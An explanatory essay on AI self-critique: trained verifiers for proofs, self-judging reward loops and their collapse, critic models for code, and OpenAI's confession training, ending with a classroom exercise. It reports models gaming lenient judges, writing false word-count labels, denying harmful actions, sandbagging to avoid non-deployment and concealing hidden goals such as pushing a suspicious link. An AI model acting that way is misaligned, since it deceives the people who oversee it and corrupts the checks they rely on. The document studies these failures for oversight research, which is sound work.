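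"Honest" in this formula means agreeing with the verifier, so the scheme depends on the verifier's accuracy, and as the proof writer improves, its mistakes become subtler and harder to catch. DeepSeek therefore had the verifier analyse each new proof many times. If enough analyses reported a fault and a majority of meta-verifier checks confirmed it, software gave the proof the lowest score that those analyses supported. If the checks confirmed no faults, the proof got a 1. Software discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians. This procedure entirely replaced human scoring in the last two rounds of training, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgements in spot checks.

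The final model could improve its proofs by repeatedly assessing and rewriting them. On problems from the shortlist for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), average proof quality rose substantially as the number of rewrites increased to seven. The model's own scores also picked out proofs that were much better than average. DeepSeek's verifier supplied the quality scores for that test, but mathematicians marked the competition results:

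| Competition | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two are gold-medal scores. On that Putnam, an undergraduate competition, the model scored 118 out of 120, and the best human score was 90. These results took a lot of computation. The system started with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 checks of each proof, then rewrote the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. On the problems it didn't fully solve, the model usually identified real faults in its proofs.

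Shao and colleagues don't report a version without the reward for honest self-assessment, so their scores show that the whole system works but not how much that reward contributed. A later system suggests that the reward may not be essential.

### AI mathematics since DeepSeekMath-V2

In 2026 an open system based on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra entered the IMO and scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained one of the system's three models by reinforcement learning. They largely copied DeepSeek's rewards, but set the weight on self-analysis to zero and relied instead on separate checks by two of the models. This wasn't a controlled comparison, since the base model and much else also differed, but it shows that a strong system can manage without rewarding the proof writer for assessing itself.

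Their tests also give unusually clear error rates for model judges. On 300 proofs, with three other companies' models as the reference, the untuned Nemotron model accepted 32% of the wrong proofs and rejected 23% of the right ones, even when all eight of its verdicts had to agree. The competition panel, which required 16 favourable verdicts from two specially trained models, accepted only 1% of the wrong proofs but rejected 81% of the right ones. This strictness was sensible because accepting a wrong proof ended the search, while a wrongly rejected proof stayed in the pool for rewriting.

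More votes didn't remove every error. All three models gave eight perfect scores each to a proof that has an explicit counterexample. In the competition, the system's verifiers estimated its total at roughly 32 points, and so did the reference models afterwards. Both overestimated the total because they credited proofs on two problems where the official graders gave one point each. Moshkov and colleagues describe this as a blind spot that model judges share.

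*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which applied DeepSeek's loop to a much smaller model, also reports that its automatic grader scored proofs too high. The grader gave DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs an average of 73.8% on a hard set of problems, about 12 points more than human experts gave them. A different scoring rule cut the gap to about four points.

DeepSeek's 2025 results on competition problems are out of date as a measure of how much mathematics models can do. Systems from Anthropic and OpenAI have since proved research conjectures that had been open for decades, including those in complexity theory that Aaronson reported. DeepSeek's method is still relevant because open problems have no answer key, so a person or a program has to check each proof.

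### When the model's own verdict is the reward

DeepSeek used mathematicians to train its verifier before using the verifier to reward proofs. A cheaper approach is to train a model on its own judgments. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B score its own answers, then trained it to prefer the ones it had scored highly. After three rounds, the model beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on a leaderboard for following instructions, and it had also become a better judge.

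The method worked mainly on that kind of task. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) observes that such methods did poorly in mathematics, and has the model judge individual steps instead. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, notes that if the judge doesn't improve along with the answers, its feedback stops being informative and the model learns to exploit the judge's faults, such as a preference for long answers. One response, called meta-rewarding, has the model also judge its own judgements and train on the results. This trains the judge too, but all the verdicts still come from the same model.

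Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, used a more cautious version for its Kimi K2 model in 2025. For tasks with no checkable answer, such as creative writing, the model compared pairs of its own answers against written criteria, and the comparisons supplied the reward. The company first trained the judge on preference data and then, during reinforcement learning, kept updating it on tasks that programs could check.

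Some of what a model learns from practice at judging mathematics or code probably carries over to judging essays and stories, but I'm wary of assuming that most of it does. When Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict which trivia questions they could answer, the skill transferred poorly to predicting which passages they could complete.

### How a lenient judge rewards wrong answers

Suppose that a judge passes 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. That is a far better judge than Gemma was of its own trivia answers. A passed answer earns a reward of 1 and any other answer earns 0. Whether this works depends heavily on how often the model is right to begin with:

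| Right answers per 1,000 | Right answers rewarded | Wrong answers rewarded | Share of rewards that go to right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 10 | 9 | about 50 | 15% |

On the hardest problems, where training could teach the most, the great majority of rewards go to wrong answers.

The usual form of reinforcement learning makes this worse. A model writes a group of answers to one problem, and training favours those with above-average rewards. Li and Shi (2026) explain in *RLVP* that the model learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. If a perfect judge marks eight wrong answers, they all get 0, which does no harm. The judge in the example has a 34% chance of passing at least one of the eight (1 − 0.95⁸, if its errors are independent). When that happens, the model learns to write more answers like the ones that passed.

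The figures so far use a fixed error rate of 5% for the judge, but training tends to raise that rate. On the problems that the model solves 10% of the time, its average reward was 0.135. Suppose the judge passes 80% of the answers written in a certain polished style, although they are all wrong. If the model comes to write all its answers to these problems in that style, its reward rises to 0.80 and its accuracy falls to zero. Testing the judge before training would have given little warning of this, because few of the model's answers had that style then.

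Selection alone can produce much the same effect. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) describes an experiment that picked the highest-scoring program from a growing number of candidates. When a learned verifier scored the programs, the scores kept rising, but the true quality of the chosen program peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell to 0.104. When the scores came from running the programs, quality rose steadily from 0.079 to 0.831.

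### Checklists and the always-yes collapse

In these examples the judge stays fixed while the model learns to fool it. If the judge and the writer are the same model, training can change the judge as well. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Soft-SVeRL* at the company Cohere, using Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. They chose requests with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit or a forbidden word. They used the program to measure progress but not to train the model, so they could see when the model's reward diverged from its real performance.

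Their method turns each request into a checklist. For "write exactly three bullet points about Paris and don't use the word 'travel'", the items would ask whether there are exactly three bullet points, whether each is about Paris, and whether the answer avoids the word. A judge answers yes or no to each of the *K* items, and the basic reward is the share of yeses:

$$R=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\rho_k,\qquad \rho_k\in\{0,1\}$$

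An answer that meets two of the three requirements scores 2/3 instead of 0. This partial credit lets the model learn even when few answers meet all three, though it also rewards incomplete answers.

Smaller questions are also easier to judge. When the open model GPT-OSS-20B gave one verdict on a whole answer, it passed 48% of the answers that met every requirement and 34% of those that didn't. When it judged single requirements, it passed 87% of those the answer met and 28% of those the answer didn't meet. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit when Gemini 2.5 Flash compared attempts at computer tasks. Its accuracy was 75% to 76% with any one of three criteria and 78% with all three combined.

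Checklist training with GPT-OSS-20B as a separate, fixed judge raised Command R7B's score on IFEval, a test of 541 such requests, from 73.9% to 84.2%. Training with the larger GPT-OSS-120B as judge raised it to 85.0%, and training with the checking program itself raised it to 88.9%. A judge that passes 28% of unmet requirements can evidently still be useful, as long as it passes met requirements much more often. The single verdict also worked better as a reward than its error rates suggest, giving a score of 80.8% with the smaller judge and 85.6% with the larger one, slightly above the checklist's 85.0%.

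Dash and colleagues then let Command R7B judge its own answers during training. Its real score on IFEval fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps, a failure they call "always-yes collapse". A model that is both writer and judge can increase its reward by writing better answers or by saying yes more often, and the reward doesn't favour writing better answers, which is harder. Once the model says yes to nearly everything, all answers get about the same reward, so training no longer encourages good ones.

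They used three safeguards against this:

- **Several votes.** The model judges each item three or eight times, so one stray yes matters less.
- **Practice at judging.** The model also trains on checklist items with known labels, and on its own recent answers. A recent item counts as met if at least 75% of the votes say yes, and as unmet if at most 37.5% do. Software leaves out anything in between.
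- **A penalty for yeses.** When an answer fails the checklist as a whole, training discourages the yes votes that it received.

The penalty is crude because an answer that fails one item may still deserve a yes on the others. That is probably why a weaker penalty worked better.

| Judge during training | Steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 73.9% |
| Itself, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
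| Itself, with labelled examples, three votes and a strong penalty | 100 | 74.8% |
| The same with a weaker penalty | 100 | 75.6% |
| Also practising on recent answers | 100 | 76.3% |
| Also using eight votes | 100 | 77.0% |
| A fixed copy of the starting model | 200 | 73.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 200 | 82.4% |

The safeguards prevented the collapse for the 100 steps the researchers tested, but the run that collapsed was four times as long, so a slower version of the same decline could still appear later. One percentage point on this test is only about five requests, so the ranking of the safeguarded versions is also uncertain.

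The model learned nothing useful from a fixed copy of itself as judge, even though a fixed judge can't become more lenient. Adding labelled examples raised the self-judging runs' results by about three points, whereas using a better outside judge added more than eight. Even the self-judging model used checklists from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, replacing those checklists with Command R7B's own lowered the result from 82.4% to 75.1%.

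### What keeps the judge honest

The methods differ most in how they keep the model's judgments from drifting. An outside anchor is anything that stays the same when the model changes its verdicts.

| Method | Source of the reward | Outside anchor |
|---|---|---|
| SCoRe | Known answers and program tests | Every reward |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | A trained verifier | Mathematicians' scores, but no new ones in the last two rounds |
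| Kimi K2, open-ended tasks | The model's own comparisons | Tasks that programs can check |
| Soft-SVeRL | The model's own yeses | Labelled examples, and checklists from a stronger model |
| Self-rewarding models | The model's own scores | None during the self-judging rounds |
| Training on a majority vote | Agreement with the model's most common answer | None |

Majority-vote training has no outside check on correctness, and it can eventually make a model less accurate. The model answers a question many times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains that this improves reasoning at first because the most common answer is often right. Later, accuracy falls while the reward approaches its maximum, often until the model gives the same answer to every problem. This collapse appears only when the training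 uses many problems. Ding argues that a push towards one answer on some problems also affects the rest, because they all share the same model. In a small model, removing the direction of change that the problems shared prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

True results help a judge most if it keeps learning from them. In a second experiment, *Proof-Carrying Cognition* compared a verifier that never changed with one that learned from the true results of the programs it had picked. Over ten rounds, the quality of the fixed verifier's choices fell from 0.154 to 0.125, while the quality of the other verifier's choices doubled to 0.306. When a judge wrongly rates an answer highest, it picks that answer, so checking its picks finds its worst errors quickly.

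A fixed judge can still be good enough to help another model improve if it has first learned from real results. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) trained a critic to predict whether a proposed change to a machine-learning program would help. Another model then improved with the majority of 16 votes from the fixed critic as its only reward. With weaker judges, the gains can be illusory. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that on medical and science questions, rewards from weak verifiers rose without a matching improvement in stronger judges' ratings. Better verifiers reduced the problem but didn't end it. Answers became more complete but less accurate and less concise, probably because it is easier to check that a point is present than to check that everything else is true.

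Most of these methods train models to give verdicts, which are easier to check against outside evidence than written critiques. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) uses browser tests to train both in models that build web pages. Its critic reads the code without running it and lists the requirements the page fails. The critic is first rewarded for agreeing with tests in a real browser, and later also for critiques that lead to a page that passes more tests. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) applies a similar idea to open-ended writing, which has no equivalent test. A judge model assesses whether the critique found a real weakness and whether the revision fixed it, so the critic's training is only as reliable as those assessments.

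## Does self-critique help people supervise models?

Developers still rely on people to rate models' answers for training, review their code before anyone uses it and check the automatic judges. These people have to tell good answers from bad ones, which gets harder as answers get longer and more technical. Checking every line of a program or every fact in a long essay can take more time and expertise than a rater has.

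When raters regularly miss a flaw, training rewards answers that contain it, and the model may learn to write answers that look right to a rater instead of ones that are right. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) cites studies in which models trained on human ratings learned to give untrue answers that people preferred.

Researchers call the search for ways to supervise such work "scalable oversight". Critiques might help because a specific objection is often easier to check than a whole answer. A programmer might need an hour to find the one bug in 300 lines of code, but only a minute to check a critique's claim that line 40 fails on an empty list. Critiques could still help if some are wrong, as long as people can reject the wrong ones without much effort.

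### Eight suggested critiques

Saunders and colleagues tested this idea on people in 2022, using the topic-based summaries described earlier. Labellers had to write as many different critiques of a summary as they could, reading only as much of the passage as they needed. The summaries came from three sources:

- the researchers' best model
- a person who did the task honestly
- the same person, who deliberately wrote a summary with a flaw that was hard to notice

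Labellers worked on each kind of summary with or without help, which made six conditions. Six labellers worked on each question, one per condition, and none had seen the passage before. Those with help saw up to eight distinct critiques written by the same model that had written the model summaries. The critiques appeared in order of the model's own helpfulness scores, with the scores shown. Labellers could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it.

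| Measure | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Model summaries in which labellers found a fault | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Average number of valid critiques | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The writers of the misleading summaries judged whether labellers had found the planted flaw and whether their other critiques were valid. The rise from 27% to 45% is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck. The share of valid critiques hardly changed, which suggests that labellers did not simply accept the model's critiques. They took slightly longer with help, mainly because they wrote more critiques. Most of the extra critiques concerned minor faults, but some concerned serious ones.

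This is good evidence that critiques can direct people's attention to flaws they would have missed, though labellers who saw critiques still missed more than half of the planted flaws. It is weaker evidence about self-critique, because people wrote the summaries with planted flaws. Labellers also reported more flaws in the model's own summaries when they saw critiques, but nobody knew in advance what was wrong with those summaries. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading critique of a good summary may look the same as a good critique of a poor one.

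The task was also fairly easy. OpenAI notes that people need only about ten minutes to evaluate one of these summaries, so the experiment couldn't show how much critiques help when people can't check an answer themselves.

### Critics for computer code

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) studied a harder task, reviewing programs that ChatGPT had written for users. The researchers trained a critic called CriticGPT, which belonged to the same GPT-4 family as the ChatGPT models in the study.

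To create most of the training data, contractors inserted a subtle bug into a program by ChatGPT and described it as if they had caught it in a review. In one case, they changed a function that made a list of *n* separate empty lists so that it made *n* references to a single list. Adding an item to one would then add it to all of them. The researchers asked contractors to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find.

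The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered program. OpenAI trained a preference model on the ratings and used it to train the critic by reinforcement learning. Raters agreed with each other more when they knew about a particular bug, because they could check whether a critique mentioned it. Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse in automatic tests.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human-written ones in 63% of comparisons on naturally occurring errors and in over 80% on planted bugs. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT each caught many more planted bugs than the human reviewers did. The reviewers came from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers for training. They reported a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review, but they made fewer comments than the models and sometimes didn't know the software library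 involved.

CriticGPT also found problems in training data that people had already approved. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked answers first rated flawless that low only 6% of the time.

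Part of that difference comes from selection, since the 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem. The critique may also have led some reviewers to rate answers lower than they deserved. The result still matters because it concerns errors that at least one person had missed. The two sets of known bugs could not include errors that everybody misses, because people had inserted the bugs in one set and had already noticed the bugs in the other.

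### Invented bugs and human reviewers

Model critics reported nonexistent bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did. CriticGPT did so less often than ChatGPT, but its rate was still high. Critiques with more claims were more likely to include both the real bug and a false one.

McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable. Their software generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and chose the one with the highest value of

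$$r+\lambda n$$

where *r* is the preference model's score, *n* is the number of passages the critique comments on and *λ* is a bonus for each comment. A larger *λ* favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs and invent more. The researchers didn't know which setting would be best for training other models.

Human reviewers improved the trade-off between thoroughness and invented bugs. In one condition, contractors started from a critique by CriticGPT and could keep, edit, delete or add comments. They often deleted comments but seldom added any. Their reviews were considerably more thorough than those by people alone and about as thorough as the critic's own. They contained fewer invented bugs than the critic's reviews but more than unaided people's, so the reviewers failed to remove some false claims. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), says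 that people with CriticGPT's help outperformed people without it 60% of the time.

The study did not test whether models trained on these better reviews write better programs, the question that matters most for supervision, because McAleese and colleagues considered that experiment too expensive. They also note that such training could fail, since critics may remove some human biases but introduce others, and a model can learn to exploit any bias that is consistent enough.

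### When author and reviewer are the same model

OpenAI now uses a successor to CriticGPT to automatically review every proposed change to its code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes this reviewer, which can read a whole code base and run programs, whereas CriticGPT saw only a short piece of code. In October 2025, the new reviewer was also reviewing over 100,000 changes a day for outside users.

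The designers deliberately let it miss some bugs in order to raise fewer false alarms, since programmers stop reading a reviewer that wastes their time. They express the value of a comment that is correct with probability *p* as

$$p\,C_{\text{saved}}-C_{\text{checking}}-(1-p)\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Suppose catching a real bug saves an hour, checking any comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment is worth making only if it has more than a 37.5% chance of being right. If catching the bug would save days, comments with a much lower chance of being right are also worth making.

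The same model reviews the code and writes much of it, so this is a large natural test of self-critique. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Of those comments, 46% led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written changes. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both kinds of code.

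In another, less reassuring test, they gave the reviewer code with serious bugs that people had already confirmed. It found a consistently larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in Codex's code, and limiting its computation reduced its performance more on Codex's code. This would be expected if Codex and the reviewer share blind spots, but it could also mean that Codex's bugs are harder for any reviewer to find. Testing a second reviewer built on an unrelated model would help settle the question.

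The reviewer caught many real bugs in code written by the same model, so shared weaknesses make self-critique less useful but not useless. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that over-reliance is a serious risk. A team may treat a review with no comments as proof that the code is safe, and stop looking for bugs that both the author and the reviewer miss.

### Training a model to confess

All of these critics had been trained to find faults. A model may also detect a fault but have an incentive not to report it. DeepSeek's proof writer, for example, called its own flawed proofs correct until training also rewarded honest self-assessment. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2026) mentions worse behavior in earlier tests, where OpenAI's o1 took harmful actions and mostly denied them when questioned.

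OpenAI's approach is to separate the reward for honesty from the reward for the answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model that newer ones have since replaced, trained to write a report called a confession. The procedure has three steps:

1. The model answers the user, and the usual reward judges the answer.
2. A further message asks for a confession. The model lists every instruction that its answer should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and mentions any doubts or difficult judgements.
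3. A separate judge rewards the confession only for being complete and accurate. This reward never affects the reward for the answer.

A model that cheated therefore loses nothing by admitting it. In one example, the user wants a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes "(12)" after an opening sentence of only 11 words and keeps labeling its sentences with the required numbers. In the confession, it admits that it missed the word counts.

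In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all answers, including those that followed the instructions, so it understates how often the model failed to confess a violation. The model would have concealed or overlooked 8.8% of its violations if it broke its instructions half the time, and 44% if it broke them in one answer out of ten.

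OpenAI reports that most of the missed violations came from real confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or a mistake the model hadn't noticed. Confessions therefore share a basic limit with other self-critique, because a model can't report a fault it doesn't detect. They also don't fix the bad answer. Their main use is to help people find the answers that need attention.

### Why honesty might pay, and when it might not

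In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) do not expect a model to learn to deceive the judge of its confessions the way it deceives the judge of its answers. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests, and a program that only tricks the tests has a 50% chance. Training will favour the trick. In the confession, a false denial might also fool the judge half the time. But the model can show exactly how it tricked the tests, and if the judge accepts that evidence more than half the time, a truthful confession earns more reward on average.

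An experiment with a deliberately weak judge supports this. The tasks required exact word counts, and the judge was bad at counting. As training went on, the judge caught fewer bad answers because the model learned to add false labels like those in the letter. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, until they reported nearly all of the model's violations.

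The argument depends on the fault being easy to demonstrate. Once a confession identifies a sentence, anyone can count its words. But suppose a judge would notice a subtler fault only 2% of the time if the model kept quiet, and would misunderstand an honest explanation and mark it wrong 5% of the time. The model would then earn the reward 98% of the time by keeping quiet and 95% of the time by being honest, so training would favour keeping quiet. The word-count experiment doesn't test such subtle faults, which are the ones supervisors most need help with.

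Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had behaved well, its confessions were mostly accurate even before training. When it had behaved badly, it often reported being unsure before training, but afterward it was much more likely to report plainly that it had failed an instruction. This is useful, but it may reflect more thorough checking as much as greater honesty, since the earlier reports of uncertainty were not necessarily lies.

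The confessions apparently got worse after training on one test. In this test, the model learns that its developers won't deploy it if it scores above 50%, which gives it a reason to answer badly on purpose. The trained model often admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues describe most of these as borderline cases. But the motive is the most important part for a supervisor, because wrong answers alone could be ordinary mistakes.

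A supervisor could also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Barak and colleagues had a monitoring model look for signs that a hint or a bias had influenced an answer. In many tests it did worse with the confession than with the written reasoning, though in some the confession helped. The comparison is somewhat unfair to confessions because they are meant to reveal wrongdoing, which these tests did not focus on. Confessions also worked when the model wrote no reasoning. A drawback of their fixed format is that a model may answer every question honestly and still leave out a problem that the form doesn't ask about.

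### Admitting a secret goal

Li, Phuong and Tan tested candour more directly, by instructing a model to keep a secret. First they trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. In half of them the model gave a wrong answer, and in all of them it truthfully said whether its answer had been right. None of the conversations involved secrets.

They then gave the model long tasks with a hidden goal. In one, it had to tutor a user while getting the user to receive a suspicious link, under instructions never to reveal this. Afterwards they asked whether it had goals beyond helping the user. They scored its replies with F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of admissions that were true) and recall *R* (the share of hidden goals that the model admitted):

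$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The original model always denied having a hidden goal and scored 0. The trained model scored 0.98, and falsely admitted to a hidden goal no more than 1% of the time. Further questions recovered 28% to 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task, compared with none from the original model. Broader questions, such as whether the model's replies were completely honest or whether it was fully following OpenAI's rules for its models, also exposed hidden goals much better in the trained model than in the original. Asking whether its behaviour could cause harm was less effective, partly because some of the goals, such as booking overpriced flights, were not obviously harmful.

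Remarkably, practice at admitting wrong answers about biology carried over to revealing a hidden goal. But the goal was written in the model's instructions, where the model could read it. A model that had picked up a bad aim during training would have no such text to read, so the experiment doesn't show that it could describe that aim. Li and colleagues also note that their method reveals what the model was told to do, whether or not the model did it.

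Other researchers have changed when the report is made or what produces it. Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, trained agents to report covert misconduct as it happened, which cut the rate of undetected cases from 56% to 6% for GPT-4.1. *Split Personality Training* (2026) uses a small add-on to the model to produce the honest report. Software switches the add-on off while the model writes its main answer, so training it can't change how the model normally behaves.

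### Confessions that are wrong

A model can also admit to faults it doesn't have. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving asked models about bad habits they had not been trained to have, such as inventing citations or promoting themselves. Llama 3.3 70B admitted to four such habits on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on 0% to 2.5%. Some of Llama's admissions may have been accurate, since ordinary models do invent citations. But the rates differ so much between models that a supervisor needs to know how often a particular model confesses when nothing is wrong.

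Asking a model about its general tendencies is less useful than asking it about a particular answer. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour from short descriptions of situations. The predictions barely correlated with what the models did (0.04), and they understated how often the models would behave harmfully. Asking instead about AI assistants in general removed most of the understatement and raised the correlation to 0.16. Even then, the answers seemed to reflect knowledge of assistants in general more than knowledge of the particular model.

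Supervisors would ideally check self-reports against a separate lie detector, but such detectors are not yet reliable either. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise lies told by open models. On new kinds of lie, the trained detectors did barely better than models given only instructions, and larger models without this training often beat them.

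The tests are also hard to trust. To know whether a detector or a confession has exposed a lie, researchers need a model that believes one thing and says another. Cooney and colleagues found that many models trained to lie for such experiments may not believe the opposite of what they say. If a model doesn't, its false statement is closer to a mistake than a lie, and a method that fails to expose it hasn't necessarily failed at detecting lies.

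## How can students test self-critique in class?

A class can test self-critique by asking a model questions with known answers. Students can then check whether the model's criticism of its own answer is right and whether the rewritten answer is better.

The exercise tests two beliefs that come naturally to chatbot users: that a fluent, specific critique must have found a real fault, and that an answer revised after criticism must be better. In May 2026 freeCodeCamp, a charity that teaches programming, published a teacher's anecdote in which ChatGPT rebutted its own earlier answer when told to. The story is a good way to open the lesson because it is easy to read too much into it. A model that follows instructions will usually write a rebuttal on request, so the rebuttal doesn't show that the first answer was wrong.

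### Choosing the questions and the model

The questions need short answers that students can easily mark right or wrong, such as a number, a name or a program they can test. The model should get most of the questions right and some wrong on its first try, so that students can see whether revision fixes mistakes or introduces new ones. Finding questions it gets wrong takes some preparation, because the best models now make few mistakes on ordinary school questions.

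For *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?*, Dickey, Mertzanidis and Psomas (2026) at Purdue University tried hard algorithm problems in several separate ChatGPT-4o sessions and kept those that it consistently failed. In *Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human–GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs*, Islam, Akgun and Billah (2026) deliberately gave their students a weaker model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. In compressed form, a model of that size needs 3 to 4 gigabytes of memory for its parameters, so it runs on many laptops. For most classes, using a weaker model is probably easier than searching for problems that a stronger one fails.

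Students may wrongly apply the results to every model. One student in that course had seen the small model hallucinate and seemed to expect bigger ones to hallucinate even more. The strongest models usually do much better. The class should record which model it tested and limit its conclusions to that model.

If a teacher tries the questions beforehand, the students still need to collect new first answers instead of counting the trial ones. Suppose a model gets a question right half the time, and the teacher chooses that question because the model got it wrong on Monday. On Tuesday the model has a 50% chance of getting it right without any critique, and if it does, the class would wrongly credit the critique with the improvement.

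### The lesson in steps

Ten pairs of students can cover 30 questions if each pair takes three. For each question, the pair does the following:

1. Work out an answer without the model.
2. Put the question to the model in a new chat, with web search and memory switched off, and save the reply.
3. Mark the reply against the answer key.
4. In the same chat, tell the model that its answer may be right or wrong, and ask it to check the answer and describe any mistake it finds.
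5. Record whether the critique names a fault. If it does, decide whether the fault is real and makes the answer wrong, is real but minor, or does not exist.
6. Ask for a final answer, and say that the model may keep its first one.
7. Mark the final answer and record one of four outcomes: stayed right, spoiled, repaired or stayed wrong.

Web search is off because a search result would be external feedback. For the same reason, the students shouldn't tell the model what mark they gave.

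Students mark the first answer before they see the critique, because a persuasive critique could change the mark. *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025) describes a system that gave students feedback on physics problems. About 20% of the feedback contained errors, and students noticed almost none of them. An answer key helps students catch such errors better than a warning to be careful does.

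The class can combine its results using a method that Hicks (2023), in *Fact checking ChatGPT*, used with a critical-thinking class. Students asked ChatGPT for short papers with references, looked up each reference and entered the result in a shared spreadsheet. Several columns accepted only fixed values, so a summary table could count the results automatically. Students worked for about 40 minutes, mostly alone or in pairs to get a larger sample, and then had a 15-minute class discussion. They found that 38% of the references did not exist, and 58% either did not exist or had wrong details. Those figures are weak evidence about current models, but the spreadsheet would work just as well for the four outcomes.

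### Reading the tally

Suppose the class gets this result (the numbers are invented):

| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 21 | 3 | 24 |
| Wrong at first | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 25 | 5 | 30 |

Revision changes the result on seven questions, four for the better and three for the worse, so the score rises only from 24 to 25. The recovery rate is 4/6, or 67%, and the harm rate is 3/24, or 12.5%. If the questions had been easier and 27 answers had been right at first, the same rates would probably have lowered the score.

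Students can also use the tally to see how much it helps to choose well between the two answers. A student who always keeps the first answer gets 24 right, and one who always takes the revision gets 25. A student who picked the right answer whenever there was one would get 28, because the model was wrong both times on the other two questions.

The gain of one is no evidence that revision helps. Seven changes can't split more evenly than four to three, so chance alone would always produce a gain or loss of at least one. If repairs and spoiled answers were equally likely, all seven changes would go the same way in only one class out of 64, on average.

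Larger samples help more with estimating the separate rates than with estimating the net gain. Three spoiled answers out of 24 are compatible with a true harm rate from 3% to 32%. If several classes pooled 300 different questions and got the same proportions, the range would narrow to about 8% to 17%. The net gain would be ten questions, with a standard error of about eight, so the classes still couldn't be confident that revision helped.

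### Two controls

As a first control, students ask the model to list the faults in an answer known to be right. The teacher should supply a worked solution and check every line for mistakes. Students use a new chat and record the same things about the critique as before. Some of the faults it lists may be real but trivial, such as a missing unit.

This control shows how strongly a critique indicates a fault. A critique is evidence of a fault only to the extent that the model is less likely to write one when the answer is right. Suppose the model names a fault in every answer when told to list faults. Only six of the 30 first answers in the tally were wrong, so 80% of the critiques would be objections to right answers. With the neutral request, the model might object to five of the six wrong answers and six of the 24 right ones. Five of its 11 objections would then be correct, which is better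 but still less than half.

*Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026), a review of teaching with AI, argues more broadly that students need repeated practice with correct answers as well as ones that are obviously wrong, subtly wrong or correct for the wrong reason. They also need independent ways to check the answers, such as tests and documentation.

The other control is to ask each question again in a new chat, with no critique. A model that picks its words partly at random will sometimes fix a mistake just by trying again. The class might get these results:

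| Method | Repaired | Spoiled | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique, then revision | 4 of 6 | 3 of 24 | 25 |
| New attempt, no critique | 3 of 6 | 2 of 24 | 25 |

Here the critique has added nothing the class can detect. Without the second row, students would probably have credited the critique with all four repairs.

A class with more time can ask the model, in the original chat, to revise its answer without first writing a critique. The model can still see its first answer, so comparing the results with those of the full procedure isolates the effect of writing the critique. Another option is self-consistency with three answers, which uses as many replies as an answer, a critique and a revision.

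### Activities in which students are the critics

Several universities have published activities in which students find and describe faults in AI answers. These activities teach students to check a model's work, but they don't test whether the model can check its own.

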